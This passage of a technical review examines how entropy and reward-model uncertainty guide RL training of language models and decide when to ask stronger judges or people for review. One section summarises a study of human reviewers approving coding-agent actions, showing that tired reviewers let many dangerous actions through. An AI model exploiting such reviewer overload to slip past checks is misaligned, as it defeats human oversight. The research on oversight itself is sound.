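Here p₊ and p₋ are the shares that pass and fail, and H₊ and H₋ are the average entropies within each group. Suppose H₊ is 0.2 and H₋ is 0.6. If learning raises the pass rate from 25% to 75%, total entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.3, even though neither group has become less varied.

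The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes with six algorithms. In all 12 final models, failed solutions had higher token entropy than successful ones. This was still true when they compared solutions to the same questions, although in two models the difference could have been due to chance. High entropy is therefore some evidence that a policy hasn't learned a task.

They also grouped correct solutions by mathematical strategy. Every trained model they could assess had lost some variety, keeping between 84% and 99.9% of the starting model's effective number of strategies. GTPO, the algorithm that kept the fewest, also lowered the share of problems the policy could solve in 64 attempts, from 92.8% to 85.6% for the smaller model and from 94.8% to 89.6% for the larger. Treating all doubt as something to remove can therefore reduce the range of problems a policy can solve. The study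 used one training run per setting, so small differences between algorithms mean little.

### Why variety helps a policy learn

In GRPO, a response with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a policy answers the date question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training shifts probability towards the right answer, 77. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, however much the wording varies.

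If a policy is right half the time, a group of eight sampled answers will contain both right and wrong ones more than 99% of the time, compared with about 8% for a policy that is right 1% or 99% of the time. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, keeps sampling until every group it trains on is mixed in this way.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* includes a training run that lost this signal. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, so almost none included a final answer to check. At 0.2% accuracy, fewer than one in 60 groups of eight responses contains a right answer, and the model never recovered.

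When a reward model replaces a checker, GRPO can turn a trivial preference among good answers into a strong one. Suppose the reward model scores seven cat names at 2.00 and an eighth at 2.01. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth name an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. Leaving out the division, as Bereket and Leskovec did to fix calibration, would keep the advantage below 0.01 and preserve the variety of names.

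### When entropy rises

Reinforcement learning usually lowers the policy's entropy, but entropy can also rise too far. Penalising a wrong answer makes it less likely without identifying a better one, so the lost probability can spread over many alternatives.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Quantile Advantage Estimation* when they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths with DAPO. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO use clipping, which typically limits the change in a token's probability to 20% per round of training. A token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, which makes it hard for rare tokens to become likely. DAPO raises the upper limit, to 28% in this experiment. This prevented entropy from collapsing, but entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it stayed high and erratic while accuracy levelled off.

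Responses with negative advantages caused most of the rise. The policy's uncertainty also shifted to less useful tokens. Early in training, the high-entropy tokens included words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often introduce a second thought. Later they were mostly words such as "so" and "let", which the researchers took as a sign that the policy was following rigid templates.

Their remedy replaces the group average in the advantage formula with a quantile. At their usual setting, training rewards only the right answers when the policy gets 60% or less of a group right, and penalises only the wrong answers when it gets more than 60% right. In the group with two right answers out of eight, each right answer now has an advantage of +2.31, and each wrong one has zero instead of −0.58. About 80% of responses had an advantage of zero.

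| Test | DAPO, one attempt | With quantile, one attempt | DAPO, best of 16 | With quantile, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.7 | 48.2 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 32.7 | 34.9 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 92.1 | 93.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

The "best of 16" columns give the percentage of problems that the policy solves at least once in 16 attempts. These percentages barely changed, so the quantile mainly made the policy more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. The large gain on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 questions, amounts to about two and a half questions. It also disappeared when the researchers added the quantile to KL-Cov, an existing method of controlling entropy.

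The best evidence for their explanation comes from testing each half of the method. With the 28% limit, ignoring wrong answers on hard questions worked nearly as well as the full method. With the 20% limit, where collapse was the greater danger, ignoring right answers on easy questions mattered more.

Rewarding entropy directly is riskier. Cao and colleagues found that adding an entropy bonus to GRPO made entropy explode and training unstable. Jin and colleagues had better results with a bonus that applied only when entropy fell below its starting level. A developer who wants to preserve useful uncertainty should probably set a minimum level of entropy rather than reward every increase.

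### Training on coin flips

*Exploration vs Exploitation* tests an extreme case of a wrong evaluator. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution got a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Other researchers had found that such training could improve scores on MATH500, and some of them attributed the improvement to clipping.

The covariance formula predicts no change in entropy here, because the rewards are unrelated to which tokens the policy favours. In the experiments, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Some runs improved on MATH500 both with and without clipping, so clipping can't explain the gains. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

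The rise in entropy comes from a second-order effect that the covariance formula leaves out. Suppose a random reward is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds between two answers by e, about 2.7. A policy split 50–50 moves to 73–27 either way, so its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.58. A policy split 95–5 moves to about 98–2 or 87–13, and its average entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.24. For two answers, the paper puts the dividing line between falling and rising entropy at a probability of 82.4% for the likelier one. For 358 of 500 training questions, Qwen's distribution was lopsided enough for random rewards to raise its entropy.

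Entropy did not show whether training was going well. Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. When the researchers switched Qwen to harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated randomly both in clipped runs, where entropy fell, and in unclipped runs, where entropy rose.

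It isn't clear why random rewards help at all. The paper calculates how much useful advantage they destroy. If n of 16 solutions are right, the average loss is n(16 − n)/16, which is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when 14 are. This may explain why random rewards harm stronger models less and let them train more smoothly, though the loss is also 1.75 when only two are right. The calculation doesn't explain why these models improve, and the paper's own lemma implies that right answers have an average advantage of zero under random rewards.

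Higher test scores don't prove that the policy learned anything from the reward model. A developer could estimate how much of the improvement would happen anyway by doing a second run with random rewards.

### Asking for help when the policy is unsure

If high entropy often means that a policy hasn't learned something, it makes sense to ask people for feedback at those points. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation* (Lam, Kreutzer and Riezler, 2018) describes a French-to-English system based on this idea. As the system wrote each translation, it tracked the average entropy of its words so far. It requested a rating whenever that average exceeded its running average for the sentence by a set margin, and again at the end. The ratings came from a program that compared the partial translation with a human one.

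Raising the margin from zero to 75% cut the number of ratings requested per sentence from 15.9 to 4.9. Quality hardly changed. On a 100-point scale, one measure of overlap with the human translation rose by 0.29 points and another, BLEU, fell by 0.47. On the test set, the system also scored 1.6 BLEU points higher than one that got a single rating per sentence, but it was getting about five times as many ratings. Lam and colleagues didn't compare it with a system that requested five ratings at random points, so their results don't show that entropy identified the right moments to request them.

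The trigger also responds more to a rise in entropy than to high entropy. If the first word has an entropy of 0.1 and the second 0.3, the average doubles and the system requests a rating. If every word has an entropy of 3, the average stays the same, so the system requests ratings only after the first word and at the end, as it always does.

*Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (Seraj, Meng and Sylvain, 2025) used a fixed threshold instead. In a contextual bandit, an agent sees a situation, makes one choice and learns only how good that choice was. The agent in this study chose labels for items in three standard datasets. When its entropy passed the threshold, a simulated expert either recommended a label or penalised a choice it wouldn't have recommended.

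The agents asked for help on fewer than 30% of steps and made better choices than agents using two other methods. One of these methods, TAMER, lets a trainer give feedback in real time, so it is the closest comparison to always asking for help. But TAMER is a different algorithm, and Seraj and colleagues chose the best threshold and expert quality for their own method. They don't report a comparison with asking at random.

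More accurate experts often led to worse results. On one dataset, an agent's regret (the reward it missed by not choosing the best label) was 101 with an expert who was right 20% of the time and 140 with one who was right 80% of the time. Seraj and colleagues suggest that poor advice pushed the agent to explore more. If so, some of the benefit came from random disruption rather than the expert's knowledge, so the missing comparison matters more.

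### Compared with asking at random

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) first picked the prompts on which the policy had the highest entropy, then picked the pairs of responses to those prompts for which DPO's implied rewards differed most. They asked GPT-4 which response in each pair was better. With models of about one billion parameters, this raised the win rate by 1% to 6% on average compared with choosing at random.

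Oh and colleagues tested the same two-step method on newer models and found little or no benefit. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which Qwen2.5-7B beat its starting version. Different versions of GPT-5 judged the comparisons.

| Judge | Random choice | Entropy-based choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4 | 49.1 |

Results with other models and judges were mixed, but choosing prompts by entropy had no consistent advantage. It also took 181 seconds per training cycle instead of 9. The entropy measure may be part of the problem, because it is summed over the whole response and so favours prompts that get long answers.

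Oh and colleagues suggest that choosing by entropy may still prevent collapses in fragile models. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, using Beaver, accuracy on standard benchmarks fell an average of 9.6 points with random choice and didn't fall with entropy-based choice. But each average covers three runs, and the spread is about what one collapse and two normal runs would produce. In another setting, with a Llama model, accuracy fell 9.4 points with entropy-based choice and rose slightly with random choice, so I wouldn't rely on entropy to prevent collapse.

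### Confident mistakes

A trigger based on policy entropy never fires when the policy is confident but wrong. Lam and colleagues give an example in which their translation system requested only the two ratings it always requests. The human translation says that a speaker "uttered one of the regime's most sinister threats", while the system's translation says that he "declared one in the most recent hostility to the regime".

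Muldrew and colleagues recognised that entropy alone doesn't measure whether a policy agrees with its judge. In a second step, they select pairs on which the policy has a strong preference, because those are the most useful to correct if the preference is wrong. But they choose these pairs only from prompts already selected for high entropy, so they miss questions to which the policy always gives the same wrong answer.

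As training lowers a policy's entropy, asking for help only when it is unsure catches a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose that early on, a policy is unsure about 400 of 1,000 answers and gets 160 of those wrong. It is confident about the other 600 and gets 30 wrong. Asking for help whenever it is unsure catches 84% of its mistakes. Later, it is unsure about only 50 answers, with 20 wrong, and confident about 950, with 95 wrong. The same rule now catches 17%. The policy has improved, but most of its remaining mistakes go unnoticed unless someone also checks a random sample of its confident answers.

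## Which scores should go to a stronger judge or a person?

The best candidates for review are responses that the reward model hasn't learned to judge and that the policy generates often, or soon will. The reward model's epistemic uncertainty helps find likely errors, and the policy's probabilities indicate how often each error will affect training. The reviewer also has to judge these responses better than the reward model does and have enough time to review them properly.

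### Sending uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test, using the pairwise reward model with distance-based uncertainty (SNGP) described earlier. They built it by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 human comparisons. Their stronger judge was DeepSeek-R1, a large model that is more accurate but much slower because it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

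For each pair of responses, the reward model produces a score gap and an uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, R1's verdict replaces the gap. A better judge raises average accuracy whichever pairs it gets, so a control sends R1 the same number of pairs, chosen at random.

The table shows the percentage of correct choices on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons designed to catch reward models that favour style over content.

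| Share of pairs sent to R1 | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 2.0% | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Sending every pair to R1 raised accuracy by 20.1 points. Sending a random 26.7% of pairs achieved 27% of that gain, while sending the most uncertain 26.7% achieved 43%.

Random selection needed 5,270 calls to reach 77.1% accuracy, while selection by uncertainty reached nearly the same accuracy with 3,188, or 40% fewer. Running time fell by only 16% because R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs.

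After R1 had judged the most uncertain 44% of pairs, sending it the rest would have added another 6.2 points. So the reward model's confident choices still included many errors that R1 could correct.

The benefit of review also depends on how much more accurate the judge is than the reward model. On RM-Bench's maths questions, R1 alone was right 95.7% of the time and the reward model 59.5%. On safety questions the figures were 92.0% and 91.2%, so there was little to gain from review. On RewardBench's chat questions, R1 did slightly worse than the reward model. A developer should compare the two on each kind of question before sending any for review, because the reward model's uncertainty doesn't show whether the judge is more accurate.

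### The gain after training

Xu and colleagues then used the same system to train policies. For each of about 19,500 prompts, the policy wrote four responses, which makes six pairs. The training algorithm, RLOO, sets a response's advantage to its average lead over the others:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \text{gap}(y_i, y_j), \qquad K = 4$$

A verdict from R1 counts as a gap of 2, 0 or −2. Suppose the reward model scores a response 1.0, 0.5 and 0.6 points above the other three. Its advantage is the average of these gaps, 0.7. If the last comparison goes to R1 instead, and R1 rates the other response higher, the 0.6 is replaced by −2. The advantage falls to −0.17, and training makes the response less likely.

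On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended questions, the starting model won 24.5% of its comparisons with an older version of GPT-4. Training without reviews raised this to 28.1%. Reviewing 17.5% of pairs at random gave 28.5%, and reviewing the most uncertain 18.3% gave 29.8%.

Selection by uncertainty therefore beat random selection by 1.3 points, compared with 3.1 points on RM-Bench when R1 judged about a quarter of the pairs. The confidence intervals, 27.6% to 31.7% for selection by uncertainty and 26.5% to 30.3% for random selection, overlap heavily. The paper also reports only one trained policy per setting, and the intervals don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. In one setting, reviewing 6.4% of pairs at random gave 26.5%, worse than no reviews. R1's verdicts are usually better than the reward model's, so that drop is probably noise, and it's larger than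 the 1.3-point lead.

Still, there is some evidence that selection by uncertainty helps, though the benefit seems small. It beat random selection at all three thresholds on Arena-Hard and, after a correction for length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, another test of open-ended answers. One likely reason for a small benefit is that a wrong comparison is only one of three that determine an advantage, and errors that favour different kinds of response on different prompts can cancel out over a training run.

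### Why the method uses epistemic uncertainty

Xu and colleagues' reward model divides its raw gap by its uncertainty, so a prediction close to 50% can come from a small raw gap or a large uncertainty. A raw gap of 0.1 with an uncertainty of 1 gives a final gap of 0.1, so the model predicts that 52% of people would prefer the first response. A raw gap of 0.4 with an uncertainty of 4 gives the same prediction.

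R1 would add little in the first case because the doubt is aleatoric. The doubt in the second case is epistemic, so a judge with broader knowledge might resolve it. Xu and colleagues' rule sends only the second case to R1, while a rule that sent every close prediction would send both.

This reasoning is sensible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the only alternative was random selection. A rule based on close predictions might have done as well. Some apparent aleatoric uncertainty comes from careless labelling, which a careful judge could resolve but more labels from the same crowd couldn't.

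### Choosing which comparisons to label

The same problem arises when a developer buys labels for training. Choosing the most useful examples to label is called active learning. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, give an algorithm with a guarantee on how many labels it needs.

For each prompt, the algorithm picks one response at random and pairs it with the response that could plausibly beat it by the most. It calculates the uncertainty u of the gap with the formula for the Bayesian last layer, in which the matrix H holds the evidence from earlier labels. The algorithm asks a person which response is better only if u is above a threshold Γ. After each answer, it updates the policy and adds the comparison to H, which lowers the uncertainty of similar pairs.

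Suppose pairs differ by one unit in legal accuracy and in nothing else, and H starts at 1. After n labels, u is 1/√(1+n). The algorithm stops asking about such pairs after 24 labels if Γ is 0.2 and after 99 if Γ is 0.1, so halving the threshold roughly quadruples the number of labels.

Ji and colleagues prove that, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors,

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{d^2}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{labels} \lesssim \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

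Regret is the total reward lost by not giving the best response, d is the number of features, and Δ is the smallest difference in true reward between the best response to a prompt and any worse one. Neither limit grows with the number of prompts.

The guarantee has little practical use for a chatbot. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the developer knows Δ well enough to set the threshold. The last layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features, so d² is about 17 million. Many prompts also have two answers that are almost equally good, which makes Δ very small and the limit on labels very large.

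Ji and colleagues' practical version, ADPO, replaces the uncertainty formula with the gap between DPO's implied rewards. It uses a human label when the gap is small and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction as though a person had made it. (The paper's formula reverses the inequality, but only this reading fits the text and the label counts.) ADPO averaged 59.0 on six standard benchmarks with 32,000 labels, compared with 58.7 for ordinary DPO with 62,000.

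Most of that success doesn't seem to come from the choice of labels. ADPO's average is higher only because of TruthfulQA, where it scored 45.5 and DPO 41.9. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averaged 61.7 and DPO 62.0. When Ji and colleagues removed the model's own predictions and trained only on the labels they had chosen, the six-benchmark average fell to between 58.4 and 58.5, with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. Ordinary DPO reached 58.6 with 35,700 labels in no special order.

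Training on the model's own predictions is also risky. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair, ADPO never sends that pair to a person to label, and training reinforces the mistake.

### Looking for confident mistakes

Muldrew and colleagues use the same gap in the opposite way, requesting labels for the pairs where it is largest. They tested policy entropy and the gap separately, as well as the two-step method described earlier. They trained models of about 800 million parameters either to continue film reviews positively or to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over nine training runs, against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

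| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy only | Gap only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Reddit summaries, 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Reddit summaries, 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

Across the paper's eight combinations of task and label count, choosing by entropy beat random choice by an average of 0.6 points, choosing by the gap by 2.6, and using both by 3.0. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the gap alone, since entropy added little and takes extra computation.

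Their explanation is that DPO makes its largest updates when the model confidently disagrees with the judge. Each update is weighted by the probability the model gave to the preference opposite to the judge's. If the model puts A ahead by 3 points, the weight is 0.95 when the judge prefers B and 0.05 when the judge prefers A. If the model scores A and B equally, the weight is 0.5 whichever one the judge prefers.

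By that measure, a large gap is a good reason to ask only if the model is badly overconfident. A calibrated model with a 3-point gap would be wrong about 5% of the time, so the average weight would be 0.09, far below the 0.5 for an even pair. Muldrew and colleagues found many confident mistakes among the pairs they selected, which suggests that their models were overconfident. A developer could check a model for overconfidence on a few hundred labelled pairs before choosing between Muldrew and colleagues' rule and ADPO's.

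Oh and colleagues later tested the two-step method and found no consistent advantage over random choice. They didn't test the gap alone. They suggest that responses sampled from a modern policy are already so informative that random selection is hard to improve on.

Another problem is that the most uncertain comparisons may be alike. If the top 100 are all about repainting costs, labelling the first few may provide most of the information available from the rest. Melo and colleagues (2024) found in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* that selecting by a simple estimate of epistemic uncertainty collected redundant examples. Their method also favours a varied set of prompts, and it needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets of human preferences. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that choosing comparisons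 by how much information they were expected to add gave better annotations when the budget was tight.

### What a review is worth

Uncertainty shows where a review is likely to find an error, but some errors matter far more than others. Suppose that one label corrects the reward model's view of a whole kind of response. If the policy will produce that kind n times, the review avoids

$$\text{errors avoided} = n\,(e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}})$$

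where the e's are the reward model's error rates before and after the review. The figures below are invented.

| Kind of response | Error rate before | Error rate after | Times in the next 1,000 samples | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful and common | 40% | 15% | 300 | 75 |
| Doubtful and rare | 40% | 15% | 10 | 2.5 |
| Very doubtful and rare | 70% | 15% | 10 | 5.5 |
| Fairly safe and very common | 10% | 5% | 600 | 30 |

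A developer who reviewed the most doubtful kind first would start with the third row and avoid 5.5 errors. Reviewing the first row would avoid almost 14 times as many, and reviewing even the fairly safe kind would avoid more than five times as many. The developer can estimate n by sampling from the policy and counting.

Policy entropy is a poor substitute for that count. A policy that always gives the same answer has low entropy, but if the reward model's score for that answer is uncertain, reviewing it could be very useful because every sample repeats it.

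Human review costs little compared with a common error. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build better reward models, each labelled comparison cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. At $0.70 per review, the reviews in the first row cost about one cent per error avoided, and those in the second row cost 28 cents.

Multiplying by n works only if the reward model learns from the review. In Xu and colleagues' system, it doesn't. R1's verdict affects only one policy update, so R1 has to judge the same kind of pair again whenever it comes up. They suggest adding the reviewed pairs to the reward model's training data. That could make each review much more useful, though one label will rarely correct the reward model's scores for a whole kind of response.

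### Rare responses can become common

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, prove a bound that weights errors by how often the policy encounters them. The errors they study come from people who misjudge what the trained agent will be capable of. Suppose these errors change the policy's choice in k situations, and people misjudge the value of the choice in situation sᵢ by δᵢ. Then

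$$J(\pi_{\text{err}}) \;\ge\; J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(s_i)\,\delta_i$$

J is a policy's expected total reward, where each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The weight d(sᵢ) is the share of time that the policy trained on the mistaken preferences spends in situation sᵢ, with later steps counting less. If γ is 0.9, a 2-point error can lower J by at most 6 points in a situation that takes up 30% of the policy's time, and by at most 0.2 points in one that takes up 1%.

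For a chatbot, a situation can be a prompt plus the text written so far, so the policy's token probabilities determine how often each situation arises. The proof depends little on where the errors come from, and a similar argument would apply to a reward model's mistakes. But the proof assumes noiseless preferences and a policy that stores a separate choice for each situation. In a neural network, one wrong label can also change behaviour in other situations. The bound supports weighting errors by how often their situations arise, but not the exact figures in the table above.

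The weights in the bound describe the policy after training, but a developer can only count what the policy writes now. The doubtful and rare kind of response makes up 1% of current samples. If the reward model scores it half a point above the alternatives and β is 0.1, the formula for the ideal policy multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its share of samples to 60%. Reviewing these responses would then avoid 150 errors per 1,000 samples, up from the 2.5 expected at the current share.

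When two responses are equally rare and doubtful, the developer should therefore usually review the one with the higher score, because training will make it more common. Repeating the count during the run also helps. But this rule will never select a good answer that the reward model wrongly scores low, since training makes that answer rarer. To find such answers, the developer needs a separate sample of unusual, low-scoring responses.

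### Reviewers who get it wrong

A stronger judge is sometimes wrong too. On the hardest comparisons in RM-Bench, R1 was right 78.9% of the time. When Muldrew and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to judge the same 50 pairs twice, it gave the same answer only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. GPT-4 agreed with itself more than 90% of the time, so they used it instead. This test is easy to run and rules out some bad judges, but it doesn't detect a judge that is consistently wrong.

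One remedy is to let the judge abstain when it is unsure. *Trust or Escalate* starts with a cheap model and moves to a stronger one only when the first isn't confident enough, with a guarantee that the accepted verdicts will agree with people at a rate the user chooses. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* adds a human expert as the last step. Escalation depends on good confidence estimates, and *SCOPE* warns that AI judges often report high confidence when they are wrong and tend to favour whichever response they see first. Its method lets the user set an acceptable error rate for the verdicts it keeps. That guarantee relies on conformal prediction, so a policy that changes during training could undermine it, as it can for a reward model's intervals.

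People's verdicts can depend on things that aren't in the responses. Dandekar and colleagues showed people pairs of videos of a self-driving car driving legally, one faster and one more cautious, and asked them to choose one from each pair. Beforehand, some participants watched a video of the car driving well, and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who saw the crash video chose the cautious driving more often (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video beforehand. The analysis covered 138 people and included only the answers they were extremely confident about. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing reviewers a representative sample of what the current policy does.

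The step that selects items for human review can also make errors. In *ACT as Human* (2025), an AI model labels data and GPT-4o picks out suspected mistakes for people to check. If 20% of the labels were wrong and GPT-4o found every mistake, people would need to check only 20% of the data. GPT-4o missed some, so models trained on the resulting data did slightly worse. Adding a 10% buffer to the human review budget nearly closed the gap on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two.

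### Reviewers with too much to do

People can't review pairs fast enough to keep up with reinforcement learning. In Xu and colleagues' run with the most reviews, R1 judged 21,363 pairs. At one minute each, that would take a person 356 hours, or about nine working weeks, while the policy waited. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 20 people, took between 10 seconds and five minutes per pair. Over about nine months, people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and automatic methods curated tens of millions more. During a run, a stronger model is usually the only practical reviewer for most pairs. People's time is probably better spent between runs, on labels that improve the reward model.

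Overloaded reviewers also make more mistakes. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical day has 50. Their system, FALCON, decides whether to send a person another case partly by how many they have already handled. It was tested on image classification with simulated experts. In one simulated pattern, the expert's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% and then declines towards 70%. At the same share of cases sent to people, FALCON was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance.

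Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simpler model to study people who approve or block the actions of a coding agent. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action on review number ℓ is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

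Turan applied this to 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of actions let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send was 72%, which let 22% through, compared with 39% when every action was sent. These results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, so they don't show how many reviews a real person can handle. Reviewers may also have different standards. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately, and one called 87 of the actions safe while another called 45 safe.

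Fatigue changes the value of every review in a queue. Suppose a tired reviewer cuts the error rate on a doubtful, common response from 40% to only 35%, instead of 15%. The review then prevents 15 errors instead of 75. If the reviewer got tired by checking dozens of rare responses, and each of those reviews prevented only 2.5 errors, the earlier reviews may have led to more errors than they prevented. A developer should put the most valuable reviews first and stop sending more when the reviewer's accuracy starts to fall. Mixing in a few pairs with known answers would show when that happens.

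## When should an agent at work hand over a decision?

An agent should hand over a decision when someone else is likely to do enough better to justify the handover, and while there is still time to change the outcome. The agent's own uncertainty and an evaluator's forecast of failure both help to identify those moments. But they describe what happens if the agent carries on, and the choice also depends on what the helper could achieve.

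An agent in the middle of a task has no finished answer for a reward model to score, so the evaluator in most of these experiments is a critic, or something similar, that predicts how the task will turn out.

### When the small model is unsure

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) builds an agent from two language models. A small, cheap model makes decisions by default. When its uncertainty passes a threshold, a large, expensive model makes that one decision, and then the small model resumes.

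At each step the small model first writes out its reasoning and then, in a separate call, names an action such as "go to shelf 2". To find out which text better predicts a wrong step, Piatrashyn and colleagues recorded 100 episodes of ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating food and putting it away. GPT-5.2 judged 856 of the 2,411 steps incorrect and the rest correct. The table shows how well three measures separated wrong steps from right ones, scored by AUROC. "Surprise" is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave a token it wrote.

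| Measure | Uncertainty about the action | Uncertainty in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Average surprise per token (perplexity) | 0.684 | 0.616 |
| Total surprise (sequence probability) | 0.704 | 0.682 |

Uncertainty about the action was the better signal on every measure. One likely reason is that an action is a few words long, so nearly every token affects what happens next. If the model is unsure whether to choose shelf 2 or shelf 3, that uncertainty shows up in one token out of four or five. In 200 words of reasoning, the same uncertainty is averaged with hundreds of wording choices that don't matter. Total surprise worked almost as well on the reasoning, perhaps because it also rises with length and a model may write more when it is having difficulty.

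The researchers chose a threshold that would have produced about five calls to the large model per episode in those 100 recordings. They then tested the agent on 400 ALFWorld tasks. The figures below are success rates in percent, with Qwen3-80B as the small model and perplexity as the trigger.

| Large model | Small model alone | Help at random steps | Help when unsure | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
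| GPT-5.2 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 80.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-480B | 68.3 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 79.3 |

The agent did about as well as the large model while calling it for about 15% of steps. With GPT-5.2 as the large model, the whole test cost $16.25, compared with $45.21 for GPT-5.2 alone and $9.22 for the small model alone.

Calling GPT-5.2 at random steps achieved 8.7 of the 12.5 points gained, so most of the improvement didn't depend on when the agent got help. The remaining 3.8 points could be partly luck, since the two success rates have standard errors of about 1 and 3 points. Still, help guided by uncertainty beat random help in every combination of models and games. Even with this help, the agent didn't always match GPT-5.2 alone. In MiniGrid, where the agent has to find a key and open a door, it succeeded 95% of the time with uncertainty-guided help and 93% with random help, while GPT-5.2 succeeded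 99% of the time.

In ALFWorld the calls for help also came late. The small model becomes less certain as an episode goes wrong, so a call is most likely when the episode has already gone badly wrong. If the small model is wrong but confident, it makes no call at all, which matters because training often makes policies overconfident.

ReDAct needs access to token probabilities, which some developers don't have. Those developers could instead ask the agent how confident it is, but the answer may be unreliable. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over the whole task also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

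Accurate confidence in each step isn't enough to work out the chance that the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step task that depends on one coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a 50% chance and so does the task. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each still has a 50% chance, but the task always fails. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25% in both cases. A critic avoids this problem by forecasting the outcome of the whole task.

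### Two conditions before a robot may act

Robot researchers have used both kinds of trigger for years, mostly in interactive imitation learning, where a robot learns by copying an expert who takes control at difficult moments. Each takeover may rescue the current attempt and also gives the robot a new example to learn from.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, trained several copies of the robot's policy and let the robot act only if two conditions both held:

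$$\|\bar a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{expert}}\|^2 \le \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{robot}} \le \chi$$

The copies' average action must be close to the expert's, and the copies must agree with one another. If either condition fails, the expert acts.

Menda and colleagues argue that the first condition isn't enough because the right tolerance depends on the situation. Steering five degrees away from the expert's choice is harmless on an open road but dangerous beside a wall, so a single τ will be too strict on the road or too loose beside the wall. The second condition compensates for this indirectly. Experts tend to avoid danger, so dangerous states are rare in their demonstrations, and the copies disagree in those states because they had few examples to learn from. In simulation, the disagreement condition alone worked better than the closeness condition alone, and using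 both worked best.

Checking the first condition requires the expert's action, so an agent at work can use it only if the expert is available even in situations the agent rates as familiar.

### Unfamiliar states and risky ones

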